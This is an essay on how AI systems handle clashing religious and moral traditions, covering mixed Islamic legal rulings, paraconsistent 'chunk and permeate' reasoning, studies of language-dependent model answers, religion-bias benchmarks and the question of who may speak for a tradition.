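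Many jurists who object to the marriage accept that a person may pray by one school's rules and trade by another's. They object to combining the schools' rulings in a single act. This is a sensible standard for an AI too. It can use different schools to answer questions about prayer and trade, but a user who asks on Monday whether she needs a guardian and on Thursday whether she needs witnesses is probably planning one wedding. If the AI answers the first question from Hanafi law and the second from Maliki law, each answer is accurate but the advice as a whole is bad. The AI should keep to one school or warn her that each school's conditions belong together.

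A marriage that follows one school of Islamic law throughout can still be affected by that school's differences with another. SeekersGuidance's *Can a Shafi‘i Woman Marry Without Her Guardian?* answers a woman whose marriage without a guardian is invalid under Shafi'i law. It says that when a father blocks all contact, guardianship passes to a religious authority. Because the woman had not gone to one, her marriage was "affected by the difference between the two schools." An AI that knew about both schools could have mentioned this option before the wedding.

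### Passing results between contradictory blocks

In ordinary logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains. Suppose an AI accepts both "cremation is wrong" and "cremation is not wrong". From the first, it can infer "cremation is wrong or the guests should eat pork". Since it also accepts that cremation is not wrong, it can then infer that the guests should eat pork. Nobody reasons this way in practice, and logicians have tried to describe what people do instead.

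One description comes from the early history of calculus. To find the slope of the curve y = x², seventeenth-century mathematicians moved a tiny distance d along the x-axis and divided the change in height by d:

((x + d)² − x²) / d = (2xd + d²) / d = 2x + d.

They then treated d as zero and got 2x, which is correct. But the division is legitimate only if d is not zero, so the argument uses contradictory premises.

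Brown and Priest's *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004) reconstructs the argument by dividing the premises into chunks that are each consistent. In the first chunk, d is not zero, and ordinary algebra gives a slope of 2x + d. Only this equation passes, or permeates, into the second chunk, where d is zero and the slope becomes 2x.

The barrier has to keep the premise "d is not zero" out of the second block, along with any consequence of it that is false there, such as "2x + d is different from 2x". It also has to keep "d is zero" out of the first block, because the division there would then fail.

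The mixed dinner works similarly if each guest gets a separate plate. In an agent's block for the Jain guest, the premise that killing animals for food is wrong yields the instruction to serve that guest no meat. In its block for a Muslim guest, the premise that halal meat is permissible yields the instruction to serve that guest only halal meat. Both instructions can pass to the kitchen, but the barrier must stop general conclusions such as "nobody should serve meat tonight", which would impose one guest's rule on everyone. Bastide's worshippers kept a comparable barrier between saints and orixás, though they did so by habit.

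Suppose an AI keeps two value systems in separate blocks, with a barrier that controls which instructions pass through. When a man dies, one block's values require burial and the other's require cremation. If both instructions pass, the AI has contradictory instructions for the same body. If only one passes, the barrier's designer has decided which funeral rite the man receives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* raises a broader objection to Brown and Priest's method. Someone who believes the conclusion ought to believe all the premises equally, so there should eventually be an argument that uses them together. On this view, keeping blocks of premises apart helps people discover results but does not justify them. Mathematicians did find consistent foundations for calculus. Similarly, an AI that answers differently in different settings needs a single set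 of premises from which all its answers follow.

### What changes a model's answers

Supporters of deferring assume that a model's answers change because something relevant has changed. Answers also change for reasons nobody chose, of which the most studied is the language the question is asked in.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT the same psychological questions in Chinese and in English. Its answers put more weight on the group and on a person's circumstances in Chinese, and more on the individual and on separate causes in English. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that when GPT was asked to choose an insurance slogan, it leaned toward one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. Telling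 the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person also moved their answers toward the Chinese pattern, but in that case the user had asked for the change.

In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) disputed the finding. They tested eight models on more questions and found that the language had almost no overall effect, although a few models shifted on particular tasks. They did not have the original questions, so they could not repeat the original experiments exactly. In one test, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which may have hidden the difference they were looking for. Their results give good reason to doubt that each language brings out a stable cultural outlook, but are only weak evidence that language makes no difference.

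Later evidence suggests that the effect depends on the model and the question. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked more than thirty models human-translated survey questions in eight European languages. The larger, instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall, but even the consistent ones all answered certain questions differently depending on the language.

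Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the official booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages for 98 percent of the votes, while a Mistral model did so for only 50 percent. The models' general opinions were also poor predictors of their votes. On an abstract questionnaire, they tended to agree most with left-wing parties, but on the referendums most agreed more with the center. Part of the change may come from the format, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums two.

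Models' answers about religion and sex seem particularly sensitive to the language of the question. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, a small test in four languages, had GPT and Claude models score topics from 0 to 100 by their value to society. Abortion, homosexuality and premarital sex generally scored lower in Arabic, and religion scored higher, while gender equality and democracy moved less. These shifts probably don't amount to deference to Arabic speakers, since the magazine The Argument found that models tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. A user may therefore get an answer that fits neither a fixed standard nor the local one.

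The differences also appear in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask for feedback on the same business plan could come to disagree about its quality. The study is limited because Claude itself labeled the values and the four dimensions in the analysis capture only 15 percent of the variation.

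#### Relevant and irrelevant details

The task a model is doing also affects how it weighs outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, some made in response to plain questions and others while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed stable, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question had a far smaller effect. A developer who measures how a model weighs outcomes in one task therefore can't assume that an agent will weigh them the same way in another.

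Some sensitivity to context is reasonable. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added morally relevant details to dilemmas, for example by turning a stranger into a relative. Most of the shifts made the 22 models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. People in a small survey shifted by similar amounts, though family ties had the largest effect on them, while consequences had the largest effect on most models. Sensitivity to irrelevant details is harder to defend. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) found that emotional pictures and stories with no bearing on the case shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even when the right answer was clear.

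Models can give inconsistent answers even when the moral theory is held fixed. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to respond to variations of one scenario using a single theory, such as utilitarianism. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in 78 percent of the comparisons in the worst case. Some of the variations raised slightly different moral issues, so some differences between answers may not be errors.

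Ajayi and colleagues tested larger models in another way. They wrote 100 series of seven statements in which one desirable feature steadily increased, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 58.6 percent of the comparisons when it could reason first and 41.3 percent when it could not. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, but the results suggest that developers can reduce incoherence by letting models reason before they answer.

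People are not perfectly consistent either. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) cites research in which bilingual people made different moral judgments in a foreign language. But a model's inconsistency reaches millions of people, far more than the few hundred a bilingual adviser speaks to.

### Where the compartments meet

An AI can safely give different answers only while it keeps them separate, and several ordinary features, including memory, can mix them. Suppose a husband who follows the Hanafi school asks a household assistant about marriage, and it saves the note "no guardian needed". When his Shafi'i sister-in-law asks about her own wedding, the assistant may retrieve the note without the school it came from. In Brown and Priest's terms, an unqualified conclusion has crossed the barrier. If the assistant saves an answer, it should also save the tradition and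 the person it applies to.

Agents that act for several people have less room to vary their behavior. A wedding agent, for example, might talk separately with two families, assuring one that the reception will be free of alcohol and promising the other a champagne toast. Each assurance respects the values of the family that hears it, but the agent can't keep both. It can handle each family's beliefs separately, but it must keep a single record of its promises about the shared reception and check that record before making another.

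Many agent systems also use one model both to act and to judge whether an action is acceptable. *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the same principle in both roles. A model wrote examples that were supposed to follow or violate a principle, then judged them without seeing its earlier instructions. GPT-5.1 judged its examples as intended more than 99 percent of the time, while the weakest model did so 71 percent of the time. Most mismatches came from poorly written examples rather than a double standard. When people reviewed 200 mismatches, they traced 82 percent to examples that did not fit the instructions and only 15 percent to a reversal by the judge. A developer would still have to fix the example writing before relying on such a model to check itself.

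Users also compare answers. Two sisters might ask, one in Arabic and the other in English, whether their brother is wrong to live with his girlfriend, and then show each other the replies. If the replies differ and neither gives a reason, the sisters may conclude that the AI agrees with whoever is asking. They would have some grounds for this, since neither asked for the standards of a particular culture.

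### One rule behind different answers

Defenders of deferring can reply that an AI is consistent if it always follows the same rule about which standards to apply. The rule might be to answer questions about religious duty from the tradition the user names, to say which tradition that is, and to state established facts the same way to everyone. The answer to a question can then change with the context while the rule stays the same. A court that applies French law to one estate and German law to another is consistent in this sense.

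Such a rule supplies the single set of premises that the method of separate blocks lacked. Both answers about cremation follow from it, and the relatives can check this if they know the rule. They are more likely to notice a few words in the reply, such as "in Islamic law", than a policy on the company's website.

However, following a constant rule is too easy a standard to meet. "Tell all users what they want to hear" is a constant rule that a company could disclose, and it would make every piece of flattery consistent with every other. A rule like "do whatever suits the context" is hardly better, because almost any pair of answers satisfies it. To be useful, the rule has to list in advance which features of the context may change an answer, and the developer has to defend that list. Testers can then change a feature that is not on the list, such as the language of the question or the kind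 of document the model is writing, and check whether the substance of the answer stays the same.

Current models would often fail a requirement to be consistent across settings. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", and that Claude's constitution does not specify how they should vary across languages. Anthropic has not decided how much of this variation is desirable, since politeness differs between languages and a warmer tone may be appropriate in Hindi. A developer could reasonably let the tone vary but still require the same verdict on a business plan in every language.

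A higher-order rule also has trouble with duties that are meant to bind everyone. The Catholic Church teaches that assisted dying is wrong for all people, so an AI that says "it is wrong for Catholics" misreports the teaching as something like a membership rule. The AI can fix this by saying that the Church considers it wrong for anyone. But if the AI then follows a non-Catholic user's values and helps them apply for an assisted death where the law allows it, it does something the Church condemns regardless of who the user is. A Catholic can still object that the rule itself takes a side, even though the AI has followed it consistently.

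## Who may speak for a tradition

A developer who wants an AI to report Catholic teaching on assisted dying can look it up in the Catechism, which the pope approved. Most traditions have neither such a book nor a person entitled to approve one. Yet blending, deferring and exposing the conflict all require someone to say what each value system holds, whether to supply the scores for a weighted sum, the material for a Jain's version of an answer, or the Buddhist entry in a list of views. Whoever does this for a tradition gains some power over its other members.

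### Religion as a rule book

Webb Keane thinks the problem starts with the assumption that outsiders can extract moral principles from a religion. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), the Associated Press story that quoted Altman's "weighted average", gives his reasoning. People usually picture religion as a rule book, an idea that comes from religions built on scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company looking for principles will therefore favor those traditions and distort the ones that do not see themselves mainly as systems of ethics.

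Villagers in eastern Java keep holding the slametan, a ritual meal, even though they disagree about its meaning. If a company asked them for the principle behind the meal, it would get several answers, and none would explain why they keep holding it despite their disagreement. In Candomblé, priests reserve much of their knowledge for initiates, so the people who know most may refuse to tell a company anything.

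Keane also thinks values depend on institutions. His example, cited in UnHerd's review of his book *Animals, Robots, Gods*, is that nobody can live by a Carmelite nun's values without a monastic system. By this standard, Wei Yuansong's plan to keep Buddhist compassion but do without monks would have lost much of that compassion.

But traditions outside scriptural monotheism have rule books too. The Buddhist monastic code told monks not to bow to laymen, and Jains have detailed food laws. An agent planning a dinner needs such rules and can do a lot with them. Keane's criticism applies more to questions about what a practice means, how strictly people follow a rule, and when they make exceptions.

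Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, doubts the categories themselves. She told Fauria that the people who practiced what we now call Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A developer who asks for "the Hindu view" is assuming a single view that may not exist. But developers can't simply drop the categories, because many people have since adopted the names and organized around them.

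### What Anthropic asked religious thinkers

In late March 2026, about 15 religious thinkers met with Anthropic to discuss how Claude should behave, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. One received an e-mail, and another heard through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. The company later sought participants from beyond Christianity, and a meeting in late April included people from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. A participant recalled in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic’s ethics gathering* (2026) that investors also attended an April gathering.

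Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups took part but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check who was missing or whether a group sent a bishop, a professor or an ordinary believer.

Those who attended were mostly impressed. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, went to a meeting of Christians from several denominations. Anthropic's staff explained how the models work, and the guests then discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use chatbots to learn to read. She told Fauria that the company engaged with religion more rigorously than others she had talked to. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that the effort seemed sincere, but he recalled participants wondering "what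 do we do with this information now that we have it."

Anthropic hopes the conversations will inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and the behaviors it tests. The one result it describes came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. They discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude often called it just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

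This is a useful idea, but Claude can't learn from it what any religion requires. Anthropic was mainly asking how good character forms, and it says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. A guest can answer that question well without authority to speak for anyone. So the number of groups is weak evidence that Claude describes their traditions accurately. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging the companies by their actions rather than their sincerity.

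Some traditions are also much easier to consult than others. Fauria reports that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican. The Catholic Church has a head, a headquarters and officials who can state its doctrine. Hinduism has no equivalent, so a company that wants to consult Hindus has to decide which ones.

### Fifteen Hindus in Bangladesh

Das, Kundu and colleagues interviewed 15 practicing Hindus from Bangladesh for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026). The ten men and five women were aged 25 to 63 and came from different castes. In interviews averaging 40 minutes, held in Bengali or English between June 2024 and April 2026, they gave their views on AI-generated pictures, videos and explanations of scripture. The researchers then sorted the answers into recurring themes.

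Several participants valued the access that AI gave them. One woman who knew little about the scriptures asked for verses relevant to stress at the office. A man from outside the traditionally priestly Brahmin caste said that caste rules barred him from touching certain scriptures. He called AI "a loophole" because he could learn what the books contained without touching them or feeling judged.

Others complained that AI narrowed their religion. One participant had seen the god Rama drawn with white skin, although the *Ramayana* describes him as dark. Another found that chatbots usually told stories about humanlike gods and rarely explained Advaita, a school that teaches a single, formless reality. A participant who asked about caste got the answer that it rests on "qualities and duties", which is not how people in Bangladesh experience it. An image generator also gave a Brahmin a headdress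 that the same participant had never seen a Brahmin wear in Bangladesh. When asked about the Bengali saint Ramthakur, ChatGPT described Rama instead.

Participants objected most strongly when AI imitated a god. They had seen videos in which Krishna gave advice on teenage romance or the goddess Lakshmi threatened bad luck to anyone who didn't share the post. One said he used to laugh at misquoted scripture online, but now felt he would be laughing at the deity. Another argued that meeting a god takes years of discipline, so an app that offers a conversation with Krishna on demand borders on blasphemy. An AI that answers from within a tradition should therefore be careful about whose voice it uses, since explaining what Krishna says in the *Bhagavad Gita* is different from speaking as Krishna.

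Das and colleagues conclude that developers should not reduce religious alignment to matching a user's preferences or a community's identity. Every explanation of a Hindu text relies on some school, region or translation. A model that follows the user may confirm the user's prejudices, and some participants reported that chatbots ended up defending caste by birth when asked leading questions. If the model follows the most common view instead, it presents one kind of Hinduism as the whole. Das and colleagues want models to disclose which interpretation they use, show that others exist, and not claim sacred authority.

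A supporter of preference methods could answer that a developer can survey smaller groups, such as Bengali followers of Advaita, which would help with the missing saint and the wrong headdress. But a survey only shows what people think a verse means, even if they all agree that the verse has authority over what they think. The researchers interviewed fifteen people, recruited partly through their own networks, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these complaints are. Some of the errors may no longer occur, since AI systems changed a great deal over the two years of interviews.

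### Measuring how models treat religion

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers at four American universities, released two larger studies in May 2026. News reports about them were confusing. Christianity Daily reported in a headline that AI models most favor agnosticism, and Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) said that every model steered users toward specific beliefs.

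*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models respond to users considering a religious conversion. In each prompt, a user says that they have belonged to one religion all their life, feel drawn toward another, and want the model's thoughts. The prompts covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism, so moving from Hinduism to Sikhism and from Sikhism to Hinduism were tested separately. GPT-5.4 then rated each of the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

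For each religion r, let J_r be the average rating when the user wants to join it and L_r the average when the user wants to leave it. The net preference is

Δ_r = J_r − L_r.

Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest scores, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. On this measure, the models leaned away from agnosticism on average. They encouraged people to become agnostic, but they encouraged agnostics even more strongly to leave. For example, with invented ratings of 4.6 for joining and 5.0 for leaving, the difference Δ would be −0.4, although both ratings are above the neutral 4. A journalist who looked only at joining could reach the opposite conclusion. The consortium also presented a third paper, which may be where the headline came from.

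The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Grok 4.20 strongly favored atheism and agnosticism, while DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned against them. Only two results held for all 20 models: they favored Catholicism and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, while the others tended to encourage it.

Israelsen and colleagues found no model actively advocating conversion, and they decline to call the asymmetries bias. Some religions don't seek converts, and some impose severe consequences on members who leave. Equal ratings would not prove fairness, because a fair adviser might warn people about a group that shuns its former members. The single prompt is also artificial, although changing its wording did not alter the overall pattern.

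Some replies included claims about how religions relate. One Gemini reply to a Hindu user described becoming Bahá'í as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past." This is the old claim that religions converge, and it suits the Bahá'í Faith, which teaches that the major religions come from one God. The user saw only the model's answer, though a Hindu teacher might well disagree with it.

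#### What models leave out

The second paper, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models mention religion when a question doesn't. The researchers gave 27 models 150 questions, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity or whether friends may lie to each other. A reply passed if it named any faith, a practice such as prayer, or a religious leader such as a rabbi. Even by this lenient standard, only about 8 percent passed.

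Wingate and colleagues also surveyed 1,125 American adults about whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. Axios reports the gap by topic:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

These figures overstate the gap for everyday questions because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. The average rating was also close to "maybe", and the survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, who may know each other's faith. The paper's abstract lists grief among the topics where models rarely mention religion, but its results list it among those where they mention it most.

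The scoring is also questionable. One reply that supposedly contained no religion suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", arguably a religious leader. In another example, a model was faulted for answering "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and no creation stories. Many people may expect such stories, but an AI that added them to every answer about astronomy would make a settled fact look like an open question.

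The finding about personal advice is more persuasive. Many religions offer confession, repentance or a ritual of atonement to people who have made a serious mistake. If someone asks how to live with such a mistake and a model lists only therapy and habit changes, it leaves out help the person might want. Wingate and colleagues suggest that the model mention religious support as one possibility or ask whether the user would like it.

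#### Who paid for the studies

The acknowledgments in both papers name the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which publishes material on Latter-day Saint history, and the Simmons Research Endowment. Joshua Coates, a co-author of both, lists the foundation as his affiliation. According to America Magazine, the four universities are Latter-day Saint, Baptist, Catholic and Jewish. In a Sinai and Synapses interview with Wingate, the host said the consortium treats religion as "special interests", as when religious communities seek better treatment in a secular society.

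These sponsors have an interest in AI systems mentioning religion more often. That interest is relevant to the choice of questions and the decision to count silence as a bias, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The researchers published their prompts and metrics, and say that the omissions are not evidence of hostility to religion. Of the three most favored religions, only Catholicism had a university in the consortium. The conversion study measured how models treat Muslims, Hindus, atheists and Jehovah's Witnesses, but none of these groups had an institution of their own in the consortium.

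### Who does the mixing

In their 1994 collection *Syncretism/Anti-Syncretism*, the anthropologists Charles Stewart and Rosalind Shaw treated syncretism as a political matter, in which people argue over who may combine traditions and who may keep them apart. People under domination sometimes build a mixture for their own use, and those who claim the right to define what a culture means sometimes impose one on others. Stewart and Shaw called opposition to mixing by people who defend religious boundaries "anti-syncretism", and observed that it often involves claims about authenticity and purity.

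Religious traditions can be mixed by believers or by the state. The worshippers of São Luís made their own arrangement of saints and voduns, although slavery and persecution limited their choices. The Zhou emperor imposed a synthesis through his state abbey. Anti-syncretism, the rejection of such mixing, can also come from believers or the state. The Candomblé priestesses who rejected the saints in 1983 were reclaiming a religion from a dominant church, whereas the Meiji government used its power to separate kami from buddhas.

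Stewart and Shaw did not think that pure traditions are more authentic than mixed ones. Both can be unique, and people establish authenticity through persuasion and power. A developer therefore has no neutral way to pick the "real" version of a religion.

An AI company that blends religions imposes the blend from above, even if it means well. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board who worries about this, told Fauria that living traditions absorb new ideas organically, while AI often "throws it all together" and so makes sense of none of them. His description is too generous to the traditions, since emperors and missionaries were also responsible for much of the mixing. But a community can usually argue about a change and reverse it, which it can't do when the change happens inside a company's model.

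Asking religious leaders instead creates a different bias, toward those who guard a tradition's boundaries, because they can give a clear statement to a developer who needs one. People who combine traditions rarely have an official spokesperson. If a developer had asked only the priestesses who signed the manifesto, its AI might have told a Candomblé initiate that her devotion to Saint Barbara was a mistake. Asking only initiates who kept the saints would have left out the reformers' case that their ancestors had adopted the saints under slavery.

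### Dissenters and the people who speak for them

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin gave the best-known warning against trusting a group's leaders in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that many cultures are largely about controlling women, and that much of this control takes place at home, where outsiders don't see it. The people who negotiate for the group are mostly its older men, so rights that a government grants to the group can give these men more power over its women and girls.

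One of Okin's examples was polygamy in France, where the government quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife during the 1980s. The wives later told reporters that they had barely tolerated polygamy in their African countries of origin and found it unbearable in France. Okin concluded that women, and young women in particular, must take part in any negotiation over group rights. She added that some women might be better off if their culture changed or even died out.

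Azizah al-Hibri, a law professor and founder of an organization of Muslim women lawyers, replied that Okin was doing something similar to what Okin herself criticized. She said Okin judged other women's traditions from the standpoint of a dominant culture, relied on outsiders' accounts of Islam, and confused the religion with local customs. She argued that Muslim women could argue for their rights from the Quran and Islamic law, as many already did, without having to choose between their religion and equality.

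Okin and al-Hibri disagree less than their tone suggests. Okin is right that a male leader's account may leave out what women think, and al-Hibri is right that a dissenter may be defending her own reading of the tradition. An AI would wrong the women al-Hibri describes if it treated leaders' views as the tradition and disagreement as secular criticism. But it would also mislead users if it presented a reformer's reading as the accepted one. If a woman asks whether Islam requires her to obey her husband, the AI should tell her what most classical jurists held, how scholars such as al-Hibri argue against it, and which view the authorities in her community are likely to apply.

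Another reply to Okin is that dissatisfied members can leave. She answered in later work that leaving is hardest for those who most need to, such as girls who have little schooling and marry early. A private conversation with an AI makes it easier to learn about alternatives, as it did for the man who could not touch the scriptures, but it does little to make them easier to act on.

People who have left a religion also know things that its representatives may not mention. When a Protestant in the conversion study considered joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 suggested reading the group's own publications, academic overviews and former members' testimonies, "both fair and hostile". This is reasonable advice, but a developer should check whether the model gives the same advice to people joining other demanding religions. Former members are not a fair sample either, because those who left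 unhappily have more reason to write about it.

### Representatives, surveys, community models and corrections

Developers have several ways to find out what a tradition holds, and each leaves out different people.

| Remedy | What it does well | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting representatives | States official teaching in detail | Dissenters, people who mix traditions, religions without leaders |
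| Surveying adherents | Shows what members believe and do | Very small groups, people who keep their views secret |
| Letting a community build a model | Uses the community's own sources and terms | Its internal minorities, communities without money or engineers |
| Giving people a right of correction | Fixes particular errors | People who never see the error or are afraid to complain |

A representative who speaks accurately for the majority of a tradition can still exclude others in it. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual companions, describes an earlier benchmark, IslamTrust, that scores models against consensus Sunni principles. The best model agreed with those principles 66.5 percent of the time. A faithful Shia answer could lose points wherever it departs from the Sunni consensus, so training a model for a higher score might make it worse for Shia users.

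A survey would find some of those users, but it can't determine what they ought to do. Even if most Catholics in a country miss Mass on Sundays, their Church still requires them to attend. Surveys also give more weight to traditions with many members who are willing to answer. A convert in hiding or a woman whose husband reads her mail may not reply honestly.

Shia Muslims have built a chatbot called hyder.ai. Its founder, Raza Merchant, says in *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) that general models know about Islam but often lack the context to answer a Shia accurately. The chatbot is meant to separate established sources from points on which scholars disagree. Where rulings differ, it is meant to say so and give the relevant scholarly position, without treating one opinion as binding on everyone. This avoids some of the flattening that the Bangladeshi Hindus described.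 However, someone at hyder.ai still decides which scholars count, and Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown also interviewed, points out that a group that trains a model shapes how users understand its faith.

A right of correction would let anyone challenge an AI's description of their tradition and require the company to respond with reasons. It would suit the participant who asked about Ramthakur, because the mistake was plain and one believer could prove it. It works less well for complaints about interpretation, since a large organization can file many objections to a dissenter's reading. The company would need to publish who asked for each change and let others contest it. Even then, a user who knows nothing about a religion won't notice that the AI has described it wrongly.

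Developers can combine these methods by using each for the claims it can support. Officeholders and texts are the best evidence of official teaching, surveys and fieldwork show what members do, and dissenters can best explain why they disagree. The AI should attribute each claim, so that it doesn't report what the bishops teach as what Catholics believe. For the mixed dinner, a Jain scholar can explain the rule about root vegetables, and a survey can show how many Jains keep it, but only the guest can say whether she will eat the potatoes.
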